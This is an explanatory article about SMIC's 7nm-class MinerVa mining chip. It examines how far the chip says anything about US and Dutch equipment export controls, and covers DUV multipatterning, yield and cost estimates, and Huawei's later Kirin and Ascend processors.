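# SMIC's 7nm MinerVa mining chip and the limits of equipment export controls

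## The chip found in a bitcoin miner in July 2022

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they are made, reported that SMIC had made a 7nm-class chip for a bitcoin miner, a machine that only runs the repetitive calculation that earns new bitcoins. SMIC's most advanced established process was 14nm, two generations older. The company had never announced a 7nm product, and American and Dutch officials had kept it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines.

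The original notice, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, is fairly careful, saying that SMIC "appears to have used" 7nm technology and that the product "may be leading to a true 7nm process". News coverage went further, with Bloomberg News' *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022) describing SMIC as "defying US sanctions". People have since cited the chip in arguments about whether controls on chipmaking equipment work. How much it proves depends on which controls applied when SMIC made it, and on what a chip this small can show about a factory.

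### Foundries, process generations and light

MinerVa Semiconductor, a Chinese company, sold the mining chip under its own name, but SMIC manufactured it. SMIC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design, as Taiwan's TSMC does for much of the world's electronics industry. Foundries offer their customers a choice of processes, also called nodes. Each process is a fixed sequence of manufacturing steps, with rules for how small the parts of a chip may be and how close together they may sit.

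Foundries name successive generations with falling numbers of nanometres (14, 10, 7, 5), but the numbers no longer correspond to anything on the chip. A process counts as 7nm-class if it reaches a certain transistor density and cell size. The lines on such a chip are much further apart than the name suggests. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a measured distance of 34 nm between neighbouring fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry a transistor's current, on TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7nm process. Density matters commercially because it determines how much circuitry a customer gets from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes hundreds or thousands of chips.

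What limits density above all is lithography, the printing step. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, washes away part of the film and etches the pattern into the material underneath, then repeats the whole cycle layer after layer. The pitch, meaning the distance from one repeated line to the next, has a floor set by optics:

smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

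Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can reduce towards 0.25 but not below it. DUV immersion lithography uses light of 193 nm, and the thin layer of water between lens and wafer raises NA to 1.35, which gives a minimum of about 72 nm. EUV lithography uses light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33 in the machines of this period, which gives a minimum of about 20 nm. Production lines stay somewhat above both figures.

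Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer its beam with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

A chip with lines closer than 72 nm doesn't need EUV. A chipmaker can build up the fine pattern in several passes on a DUV machine (multipatterning), though this takes more time and money. Other companies had done this before SMIC. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, TechInsights' Dick James points out that TSMC and Intel both made 7nm products this way. He blames the high-profile EUV ban for the belief among journalists and politicians that 7nm is impossible without EUV.

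### The controls in force when SMIC made the chip

SMIC tried to buy an EUV machine. CDRinfo's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System* (2018) relayed a Nikkei Asian Review report that SMIC had ordered one from ASML, with delivery expected by early 2019. The machine never shipped, and Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* explained why. The Dutch government had granted ASML an export licence in 2018 for a Chinese customer, which ASML never named and which Nikkei and others identified as SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale outright. They could require a US licence for a foreign-made product only if American components made up more than 25% of its value, and a Commerce Department audit found that the EUV machine fell short of that.

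US officials instead lobbied the Dutch government, holding at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and when Rutte visited the White House in July, US officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 on shipments of older machines.

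In December 2020, the US Commerce Department put SMIC and ten affiliates on the Entity List, citing links to the Chinese military that SMIC denies. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell SMIC anything covered by US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", which the bureau defines as 10nm and below, with EUV as its one named example. Officials would decide all other applications case by case. The rule is therefore narrower than the ban on equipment for 10nm and below that news reports often describe.

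The word "uniquely" greatly weakened the restriction. An etching machine that can serve both 14nm and 7nm lines is not uniquely required for 7nm, and most of the machines on the two lines are the same. SMIC had told analysts in mid-2020 that much of its 14nm equipment could make more advanced chips, according to Bloomberg News. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, which drew wide attention to the teardown, put the overlap at "almost all". The law firm Hughes Hubbard noted at the time that the rule did not specify which items met the test.

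Commerce officials seem to have believed that the restrictions would keep SMIC from producing chips at 10nm and below. One told reporters that SMIC "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to do so, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) quotes the same official calling the measure a "forward-looking technology redline". The official may well have been right about the tools, but SMIC already owned a working 14nm line and could apply for licences to add to it. Licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021 showed approvals for $40 billion of exports to SMIC over six months, with fewer than 1% of licences denied. SMIC cannot have bought more than a fraction of what officials approved, because its entire revenue for 2020 was $3.9 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2020*. The total also does not separate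 equipment useful at 7nm from supplies for much older lines. Still, the data suggest that case-by-case review seldom ended in a refusal.

The listing also did not cover ASML's older machines. Caixin's *Sanction-Hobbled SMIC to Keep Doing Business With Major Western Supplier* (2021) reported that SMIC had agreed to buy $1.2 billion of ASML equipment between March 2020 and March 2021. ASML said that the deal covered DUV technology and that it needed no American licence for this.

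According to MinerVa's website, mass production began in July 2021, seven months after the Entity Listing and fifteen months before the much broader American rules of October 2022. The chip is therefore evidence about the EUV refusal and the "uniquely required" rule, but not about later controls.

The chip is a weak test even of the Entity Listing, because SMIC had nearly finished developing the process that the listing was supposed to prevent. According to 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, SMIC and a customer called Innosilicon announced during 2020 that they had taped out a chip (finished the design and sent it for manufacture) on SMIC's new process. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* reported that SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, wrote a letter in December 2020, the month of the listing, saying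 that 7nm risk production would begin the following April. Risk production is the trial stage in which a foundry fixes faults before making chips in quantity. SMIC's annual report, signed on 31 March 2021, lists its second generation of fin-based transistors as already in risk production.

### What was inside the machine

TechInsights bought the miner on the open market. The chip measures 4.6 by 4.2 mm, or 19.3 mm². Each machine holds three circuit boards of 120 chips each and draws 3,300 watts, so each chip accounts for about nine watts.

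The 360 chips in one miner take up about 6,950 mm² of silicon. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for roughly ten miners before allowing for faulty chips and partial ones around the wafer's edge. A thousand miners would need something like a hundred wafers. A company could therefore advertise and ship this product, and honestly describe it as being in production, while its foundry made very few wafers with the new process.

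Nobody outside the two companies knew how many chips had been made. MinerVa claimed "mass production" without naming its manufacturer. TechInsights wrote of a "low-volume production product", and its Jason Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, expected SMIC's capability to be "very limited". SemiAnalysis thought that SMIC should be able to raise output to very large volumes over time. That forecast depended on equipment and money, so examining the chip could not confirm or refute it. SMIC declined to comment, and the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough* found no mention of 7nm-grade technology in the company's financial statements. A person familiar with the matter confirmed to Bloomberg News that SMIC made the chip, which gives the teardown's identification some further support.

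A mining chip is also about the easiest first product a foundry could choose. It is small, so a stray flaw ruins little silicon. It consists largely of one calculating circuit repeated many times, and a chip that runs a bit slow still earns its owner some money, whereas a phone processor with one bad block may be scrap. TechInsights said in its follow-up analysis that mining is also less sensitive to variation in the manufacturing process, according to the trade journalist Peter Clarke in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. A working miner chip therefore proves that SMIC could make the structures, but it is very little evidence of how many good copies of a large, complicated chip SMIC could get from a wafer.

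### Is it really 7nm?

The dispute over whether to call SMIC's process 7nm began before the chip existed. Steve Gu's *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm* (March 2020) called reports of a coming SMIC 7nm process incorrect and said SMIC had only compared its next process favourably with its rivals' 7nm. When the teardown appeared, Clarke's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* still held that the industry generally saw the process as closer to 10nm, and added that informed people had been expecting such a chip for some time.

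The most useful account is *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), by the process analyst Scotten Jones. He first compares three pitches of SMIC's process with those of TSMC's 10nm process. Fin pitch is the spacing of the fins. Contacted poly pitch is the spacing from one transistor gate, the switch that turns the current on and off, to the next. Metal 2 pitch is the spacing of the wires in the second metal layer, just above the transistors. SMIC's fin pitch is wider than TSMC's and the other two pitches are the same, so on pitch alone SMIC's process is a relaxed 10nm process.

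Density depends on cell height as well as pitch. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that sit in rows of fixed height. That height is measured in tracks, the number of metal wires that fit across the cell. TSMC's 10nm cells are 8.25 tracks tall and Samsung's are 8.75. SMIC's cells are 6 tracks tall. With the same wire spacing, a 6-track cell is 27% shorter than an 8.25-track cell, so nearly 1.4 times as many fit in the same area if nothing else changes.

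SMIC also made its cells narrower by using single diffusion breaks. Neighbouring cells need an electrical gap between them, and a single break uses one dummy gate for it instead of the two typical of older layouts, which narrows each cell by roughly one gate pitch. TSMC did not adopt single breaks until its second generation of 7nm. With both savings included, Jones puts SMIC's densest logic at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, very close to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. He calls SMIC's a 7nm "class" process and an acceptable alternative to theirs.

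In August 2022, TechInsights also concluded, by comparing cell dimensions, that SMIC belonged in the 7nm group with Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Clarke, who reported this, noted that the public documents did not give the pitch of the first metal layer, one of the measurements that define a process.

The two camps were mostly measuring different things. Customers buy density, and by that measure the label is fair. The pitches better show what SMIC's engineers could get out of their lithography machines, and by that measure the label is too generous, since SMIC reached 7nm density with pitches no harder to print than TSMC's at 10nm. Jones also reads the wide gate pitch as a sign of difficulty. That pitch has to fit the gate, the electrical contact and the insulating spacer between them, and a foundry that cannot yet make all three small enough without losing performance will use a wider pitch.

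TechInsights also cautioned, in a passage quoted by 3DTested, that a full 7nm process needs dense memory as well as dense logic. Most processors keep their working data in on-chip memory built from millions of identical bitcells, each storing one bit, and foundries find these cells hard to shrink. Miners need very little memory, so this chip "likely demonstrates the logic part but not the bitcell aspect". TechInsights first found dense bitcells in a Chinese-made chip of this class in 2023, in the processor of a Huawei phone.

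SMIC calls the successors to its 14nm process N+1, N+2 and so on. SemiAnalysis identified the miner's process as N+2 in July 2022, and 3DTested could not tell which it was. TechInsights settled on N+1 in its detailed study, *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET Advanced CMOS*. Ahmad and Wagner, writing for SemiAnalysis in 2026, also say N+1. SMIC used N+2 for the 2023 Huawei chip.

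### "A close copy of TSMC", "without Western equipment"

TechInsights started the talk of copying. Its first brief, which SemiAnalysis quoted, said initial images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". The claim was easy to believe because TSMC had sued SMIC over copied technology in 2002 and 2006. By the time Wccftech's *China's Largest Chipmaker Copied TSMC's Chip Designs Say Reports* passed on a story from Taiwan's United Daily News, the claim had grown into an accusation that SMIC copied TSMC's 7nm "designs". That confuses the foundry's process with the chip's design, which belongs to the customer.

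Jones's measurements do not fit a close copy of TSMC's first 7nm process. Every pitch is looser, and SMIC's process has a single diffusion break, which TSMC's lacked. He allows that SMIC may have adopted elements of TSMC's process. In a later comparison, TechInsights described "many similarities", which is much milder than its first phrase. Former TSMC staff could certainly have brought know-how to SMIC. SemiAnalysis lists the poaching of TSMC staff among the reasons for SMIC's progress, and Liang had been a senior researcher at TSMC. Cross-sections of a chip can't show where its makers got their know-how, but the physical evidence points to a related process with its own compromises.

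The claim that SMIC managed without Western equipment is less well supported. It comes from a TechInsights headline, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. The text below the headline mentions only restrictions on "the most advanced equipment technologies", which is true but much narrower. Abt explained that TechInsights' analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions, but that "there is no way to specifically identify" the tools that made them.

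Purchase records are better evidence than microscopy of what equipment SMIC used, and they suggest that it relied on foreign scanners. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon were selling the immersion scanners that a 7nm-class line needs, and SMIC had committed $1.2 billion to ASML in the year before MinerVa's production date. No public record ties a particular machine to this chip. The reporting is more direct for SMIC's next 7nm-class process, where Fortune (2024) reported that American chipmaking equipment helped produce the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro.

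## How 7nm chips are made without EUV, and at what yield and cost

A single exposure on a DUV immersion scanner, the machine that projects the pattern onto the wafer, can print lines about 80 nm apart. That is a little above the theoretical floor of 72 nm, because a production line works with a k₁ nearer 0.28 than 0.25:

2 × 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 80 nm

SMIC's chips fit this well. On the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process, Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in three of the middle wiring layers. Chipmakers tend to set the pitch of such layers at the limit of a single DUV exposure, because a finer pitch requires extra steps.

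The fins and the lowest wires need a pitch of 40 nm or less, so SMIC has to take the extra steps on those layers.

### Dividing a pitch by two and by four

One way to double the number of lines is to print half of them, then print the other half in the gaps with a second mask. The second exposure has to land exactly midway between the first lines, and any misalignment (engineers call it overlay error) leaves the spacing uneven. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) produces the extra lines without a second exposure. To turn an 80 nm pitch into a 40 nm one, the chipmaker goes through five steps:

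1. Print lines of a temporary material at an 80 nm pitch and trim them to about 20 nm wide. These are the cores.
2. Coat everything with an even film about 20 nm thick, which covers the tops and sides of the cores and the floor between them.
3. Etch straight down. The film disappears from the flat surfaces but stays on the sides of the cores.
4. Dissolve the cores. Two thin walls, called spacers, now stand where each core stood.
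5. Etch the layer underneath, with the spacers as the mask.

The film's thickness now sets the width of the lines, and chipmakers can control it very finely. The spacing still depends on the cores. If the cores are 2 nm too wide, the gaps between the walls alternate between 22 and 18 nm.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the coating and etching, using the first spacers as the new cores. This turns each printed line into four and reduces an 80 nm pitch to 20 nm, which Jones considers small enough even for a 3nm process.

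Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of about 32 nm in SMIC's N+3 process. From the sequence of fins in the processor cores and the memory, they worked out that SMIC prints lines at a 128 nm pitch and then divides that pitch by four. An immersion scanner can easily print lines at 128 nm, but it is hard to deposit and etch two rounds of film evenly across a whole wafer.

The lowest wires on the same chip, at a 32.5 nm pitch, also appear to be made with SAQP, and their widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, as expected with that method. The next two layers up have pitches of 38 and 40 nm and appear to be made with SADP. A 38 nm pitch requires printing at a 76 nm pitch, with a k₁ of about 0.27, so SMIC is working close to the theoretical minimum. On the older N+2 process, the lowest wires had a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning could still produce. Ahmad and Wagner expect that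 a further shrink would require quadruple patterning for two more wiring layers.

### What the extra steps cost

Spacers form long, unbroken parallel lines that also wrap around the ends of the cores. A circuit needs short separate pieces, so the chipmaker has to cut the lines, and each set of cuts takes another mask and another exposure. Self-alignment doesn't help position the cuts, which at this generation have to land within 3 or 4 nm of their intended place to avoid clipping the neighbouring lines. Jones regards the number of cut masks as the tradeoff for reaching a 20 nm pitch.

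Chip designers also have less freedom, because wires on the finest layers have to run in one direction on a fixed grid, with few choices of width. Jones expects these rules to get stricter and costs to rise sharply below 7nm.

Each added step can also ruin chips. If each of 60 layers ruined 1% of the remaining good dies, only about 55% would survive.

Scanner time also limits output. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, put SMIC's N+2 process at more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. They assumed that a scanner exposes 165 wafers an hour, half of what ASML claims for its newest model in that series. A scanner running around the clock would make about 120,000 exposures a month, enough for 2,000 finished wafers. They had heard that SMIC would have 15 scanners in its first 7nm factory, and estimated that these would produce about 30,000 wafers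 a month. The calculation allows no time for repairs, and any layer that needs an extra mask would lower the total, but older machines could take over some of the less demanding layers.

TSMC had already used these methods when SMIC adopted them. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC expanded its EUV-free 7nm process to over 100,000 wafers a month, at very high yield, using a scanner that Chinese companies could still buy in 2023. EUV machines at the time exposed only about 1,500 wafers a day, compared with 6,000 for an immersion scanner, so a layer that took three DUV exposures could still be finished sooner on DUV. Apple's A12 phone processor, which TSMC made at 7nm, had a yield above 90%, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

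A 7nm line without EUV does not necessarily have poor yields, but experienced companies have failed at it. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up on 7nm in 2018 because of the cost. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (2023), pointed out that Intel had struggled for years with a process comparable to SMIC's. SMIC at least knew that 7nm was possible without EUV. Clarke reported that TechInsights estimated SMIC went from 14nm to 7nm in two years, while TSMC took three years from 16nm and Samsung took five from 14nm.

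### Why small chips come first

The simplest model of yield assumes that flaws land on a wafer at random:

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the defect density. A × D is the average number of flaws per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. The table applies it to the MinerVa chip, to the Kirin 9000S that SMIC made for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, and to the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI chip.

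| Die | Area | D = 1 | D = 0.24 | D = 0.14 | D = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa miner | 19.3 mm² | 82% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Kirin 9000S | 107 mm² | 34% | 77% | 86% | 93% |
| Ascend 910B | 666 mm² | 0.1% | 20% | 39% | 63% |

With one flaw per square centimetre, SMIC could sell four out of five small miner chips but almost no large AI chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis explained in the ChinaTalk interview that this is why foundries normally start a new process with small chips and move to data-centre processors as flaws become rarer.

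These percentages are only illustrations. Real chips tolerate some flaws, because designers include spare circuits and can switch off a damaged block. But many chips without an outright fault still fail because they run too slowly or draw too much power. The parametric yield is the share of chips that meet their speed and power targets, and Patel thinks most losses in the industry come from chips that miss them. Small variations in the width of fins and wires cause these losses, and TechInsights noted that mining is less sensitive to such variations.

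### What outsiders think the yield is

SMIC does not publish its yields. The public figures come from anonymous sources or outside analysts, and they refer to different chips in different years.

The optimistic case dates from September 2023, just after the Mate 60 Pro came out. Some commentators were putting the yield of its processor at 10%, which Patel and colleagues called nonsense. They had heard that the defect density was about 0.14, roughly twice TSMC's, but admitted this was hearsay. They also noted that the fins and wires in TechInsights' images looked clean, and that phones with the chip performed similarly in tests that owners posted online. When yields are low, companies tend to accept weaker chips, so performance varies between phones of the same model. The performance of an earlier Qualcomm processor made by Samsung had varied by as much as 10%.

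The phones' uniformity is fair evidence against a disastrous yield, but it can't show that the yield was good. The phones contain only chips that passed, so they would look just as uniform if Huawei had thrown away many weak ones.

A later estimate for the same months is much lower. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen, who put SMIC's 7nm yield below 40% at launch in the second half of 2023 and at 60–70% by 2025. If random flaws caused all the losses, a 40% yield on the Kirin 9000S would mean a defect density of about 0.86, six times the rumoured figure. Parametric failures could explain part of the gap, and Patel and colleagues said they didn't know the parametric yield.

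The most widely repeated numbers come from the Financial Times (FT) in February 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, which relayed them, SMIC was charging 40–50% more than TSMC for 5nm and 7nm products, and its 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. The FT's own text doesn't specify which process or chip the yield figure refers to, and this matters because the yield gap depends on die size. If SMIC's defect density were 0.24 and TSMC's 0.07, SMIC's yield would be about a third of TSMC's on the big AI die (20% against 63%) but more than four-fifths of it on the phone die.

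TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated the same two figures a year later, but applied them only to 5nm. The figures probably come from the earlier report, so they shouldn't count as a second estimate. Engineers who spoke to Asia Times in February 2024 were more optimistic about yield and thought SMIC might reach 50% at 7nm and 30–40% at 5nm.

CSIS gives the most detailed account of yields for AI chips. It calculates that about 80 Ascend 910B dies fit on a wafer, and a source told it that roughly 16 of them are fully functional, a yield of 20%. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, joins two such dies in one package, and CSIS's sources say that about a quarter of the packages fail during assembly. A wafer would therefore produce around six working 910Cs. CSIS partly blames the low yield on a shortage of inspection and measurement tools, which engineers need to find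 the causes of flaws. American export controls cover many of these tools. Low output also holds yields down, since engineers learn from each batch.

The Financial Times had reported a figure twice as high weeks earlier. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* relayed the newspaper's claim that the yield was close to 40%, that the production line was profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS's industry sources rejected this. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted chips that work at reduced performance, for which Huawei has few buyers. If so, both figures could come from the same wafers. It is also hard to judge SMIC by the 910C, because many of the chip's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

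CSIS puts SMIC's yield on phone processors at 50–70%, which agrees with TD Cowen's figure but is hard to reconcile with 20% on the Ascend. By the simple formula, a 70% yield on a 107 mm² die implies about 0.33 defects per cm², and at that density the Ascend should yield only 11%. A plausible explanation is that the AI chip's many identical units leave more room for spares, while phone chips lose more to speed and power limits. According to CSIS, Nvidia's defect-free yield at TSMC in 2020 was only about 41.5%, so 20% for a die this large is poor but not as bad as it sounds.

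In 2023, SemiAnalysis predicted that SMIC would probably be able to make large AI dies within two years. SMIC did make them, but by September 2025 the firm was less optimistic. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor and blame immaturity, export controls and the size of the Ascend die. They say small phone chips made better business sense for SMIC at that point.

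Evidence from 2026 is indirect. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) cites reports that 7nm yields were weighing on the company's margins, but gives no percentage. Ahmad and Wagner judge that N+3 does not match TSMC's N6 on maturity or cost. The best clue may be the design of Huawei's chips. The research institute Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm², where the 910C used two of about 665 mm², and thinks yield is the likely reason. At a defect density of 0.24 per cm², the smaller die would yield 38% instead of 20%, and SMIC would get nearly twice as much good silicon from each wafer.

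A single yield figure for SMIC leaves out important differences between chips. For phone chips in 2025, 60–70% seems reasonable because two sources roughly agree on it, though both may have drawn on the same industry talk. For the large Ascend dies, 20% is better supported than 40% if only fully working chips count.

### What it costs, and who pays

Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated in 2023 that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60%. Lithography is about 30% of the cost of a 5nm wafer, so the whole wafer would cost nearly 20% more. They thought this would be affordable with state subsidies, but said lower yields would make the actual increase larger. The engineers quoted by Asia Times said the cost could be several times higher than with EUV.

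Much of that gap could come from yield. If SMIC's wafers cost 20% more than TSMC's, and defect densities are 0.24 for SMIC and 0.07 for TSMC, as above, each good phone die costs about 1.4 times as much as TSMC's, and each good Ascend die about 3.7 times as much. For the Ascend, the higher wafer cost matters much less than the loss of four dies out of five.

The 40–50% premium that the Financial Times reported is in SMIC's prices, and its costs may be quite different. SMIC could be charging more because its customers have no other supplier, or less because the state covers part of its costs. Foundries also usually sell whole wafers, so the customer bears the loss from bad dies. If the premium is per wafer, Huawei's extra cost per working chip is higher than 40–50%.

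SMIC can bear such costs, which would ordinarily drive its customers to TSMC, partly because Huawei can't switch. TSMC needs an American licence to serve Huawei and, as Tom's Hardware noted, usually cannot get one. The Chinese state also wants domestic chips for reasons other than profit. The Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative* describes SMIC as willing to tolerate much lower yields and the resulting costs, and forecasts continued generous state support, including through a third round of the national chip investment fund. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered in comments to the Financial Times whether the 5nm plan was just a demonstration for the government, and said, "If money is no object, then it might happen."

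SMIC as a whole is doing well. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Luke James, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue rose 36.1% from a year earlier, net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million, and factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), published in November by the state-owned Global Times, gives third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, another record. These results show that SMIC can carry an expensive advanced line without getting into financial trouble, but not that 7nm chips make money. SMIC's co-chief executive credited the strong third quarter to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which don't need a 7nm process.

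Subsidies can cover the cost of wasted silicon, but they can't recover the machine time. A wafer takes just as long to process whether it yields 16 good AI dies or 50. SMIC can make up the lost output only by adding machines, either from suppliers allowed to sell to it or from Chinese toolmakers whose machines are good enough.

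## From the mining chip to Huawei's phones and AI chips

In August 2023, a year after the mining chip made news, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a processor that Huawei designed and SMIC made, the Kirin 9000S. TSMC had made Huawei's processors until American rules ended the arrangement in 2020. Huawei then had to use Qualcomm chips in its flagship phones, and export controls limited these to 4G versions.

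### What a phone processor proves

TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die, then measured the pitches of the gates, fins and lowest wires. The pitches were smaller than on SMIC's 14nm chips and larger than on other companies' 5nm chips, and the firm concluded that SMIC had used N+2. The die measures 107 mm², more than five times the area of the mining chip.

It also combines general-purpose, graphics and AI cores, which must all reach their speeds on battery power. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* calls N+2 the most advanced Chinese non-EUV process the firm had found that supports everything such a chip needs, including the dense memory cells that the miner lacked. The number of these cells makes them a severe test of a process. In the Kirin 9020, a later phone chip on the same process, the large shared memory holds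 18 megabytes, or about 150 million cells, and a process with a systematic memory fault could not produce such a chip.

US officials played down the chip. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on 19 September that there was "no evidence" China could produce these chips at scale. CSIS thought the yield might be as low as 15% and that Huawei might ship the phone only in small numbers. Thea Kendler, assistant commerce secretary for export administration, later told a House panel that "neither the performance nor yields may match the market of the device". According to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*, she added that the chip performed worse than the chips Huawei had years earlier.

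Kendler was right about performance. The Kirin 9000 of 2020, which TSMC made on its 5nm process, ran at higher clock speeds than the newer chip. The two dies are almost the same size, but Huawei fit less into the newer one. Ahmad and Wagner note that it has one large AI core instead of two, probably to save area.

Raimondo's statement was reasonable a few weeks after the launch, but it didn't hold for long. Huawei used N+2 for two more generations of phone chips, and the quantities are modest for a foundry of SMIC's size. About 600 dies of 107 mm² fit on a wafer. At a 60% yield, 30 million phones a year would take about 7,000 wafers a month, and CSIS put SMIC's 7nm output at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025. According to figures from the research firm IDC in AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026), Huawei's phone shipments in China rose 13% in the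 first eight months of 2026 while the whole market shrank by 7%.

### N+3 and the distance to the leading edge

SMIC's next process appeared in November 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor of the Mate 80 series. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established that the process is a further development of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and remains "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Observers' earlier guesses had ranged from an improved N+2 to a true 5nm process.

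In their June 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced the gate pitch and the cell height by about 9.5% each. It also placed the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which N6 does not do. Reversing the two reductions gives a density of about 93 million for N+2.

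| Process | Chip | On sale | Die area | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | MinerVa miner | 2021 | 19.3 mm² | 89 million |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S | 2023 | 107 mm² | about 93 million |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 | 2025 | about 140 mm² | 113 million |

Density therefore rose by a little over a quarter in about four years, and nearly all of the increase came in the last step. The move from N+1 to N+2 added little density, but it mattered because it took SMIC from making a simple logic chip to making complete processors in volume.

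The finished chip compares less well than its density suggests. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's current efficiency cores, the small cores that handle light work, draws 1 watt and is 20% faster at integer calculations, so it does more than five times the work per watt. This isn't a clean measure of SMIC's manufacturing, because Apple's cores are better designed, TSMC makes them on much newer processes, and designers push a phone's fastest core to speeds where it wastes power. The fast core of Apple's M1 from 2020 is a fairer comparison, and it is 57% faster than Huawei's at similar power. Overall, Ahmad and Wagner place the Kirin 9030 Pro level with Android flagships about three years old.

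SMIC's lag behind TSMC has grown since 2023. CSIS dated TSMC's full-scale 7nm production to 2019, which put SMIC four to five years behind when the Mate 60 Pro came out. TSMC was making 5nm chips for Huawei in 2020, and six years later SMIC still has no process as dense. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 could reach that density, about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, but expect the step to be harder, slower and more expensive than the last one. By then TSMC will have moved beyond its current 3nm and 2nm processes.

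### Stacking one die on another

Huawei's response is to stack circuits vertically, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers divide a circuit between two dies and bond them face to face, so signals travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across one die. The shorter wires reduce delay and energy use. The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out on 7 September 2026, according to *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance* (Li and Ma, 2026). Huawei claims a 42% performance gain for the first phone to use the chip and 31% for the top models of the Mate 90 series.

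The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die is on N+3 and does most of the computing, while the lower die is on N+2, though neither company has confirmed the processes. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of its usable area. Downing (2026) notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly memory and input-output circuits. This first version is therefore closer to the stacked memory that the American chip designer AMD already sells than to a full division of logic between two layers, although each major block has parts on both dies.

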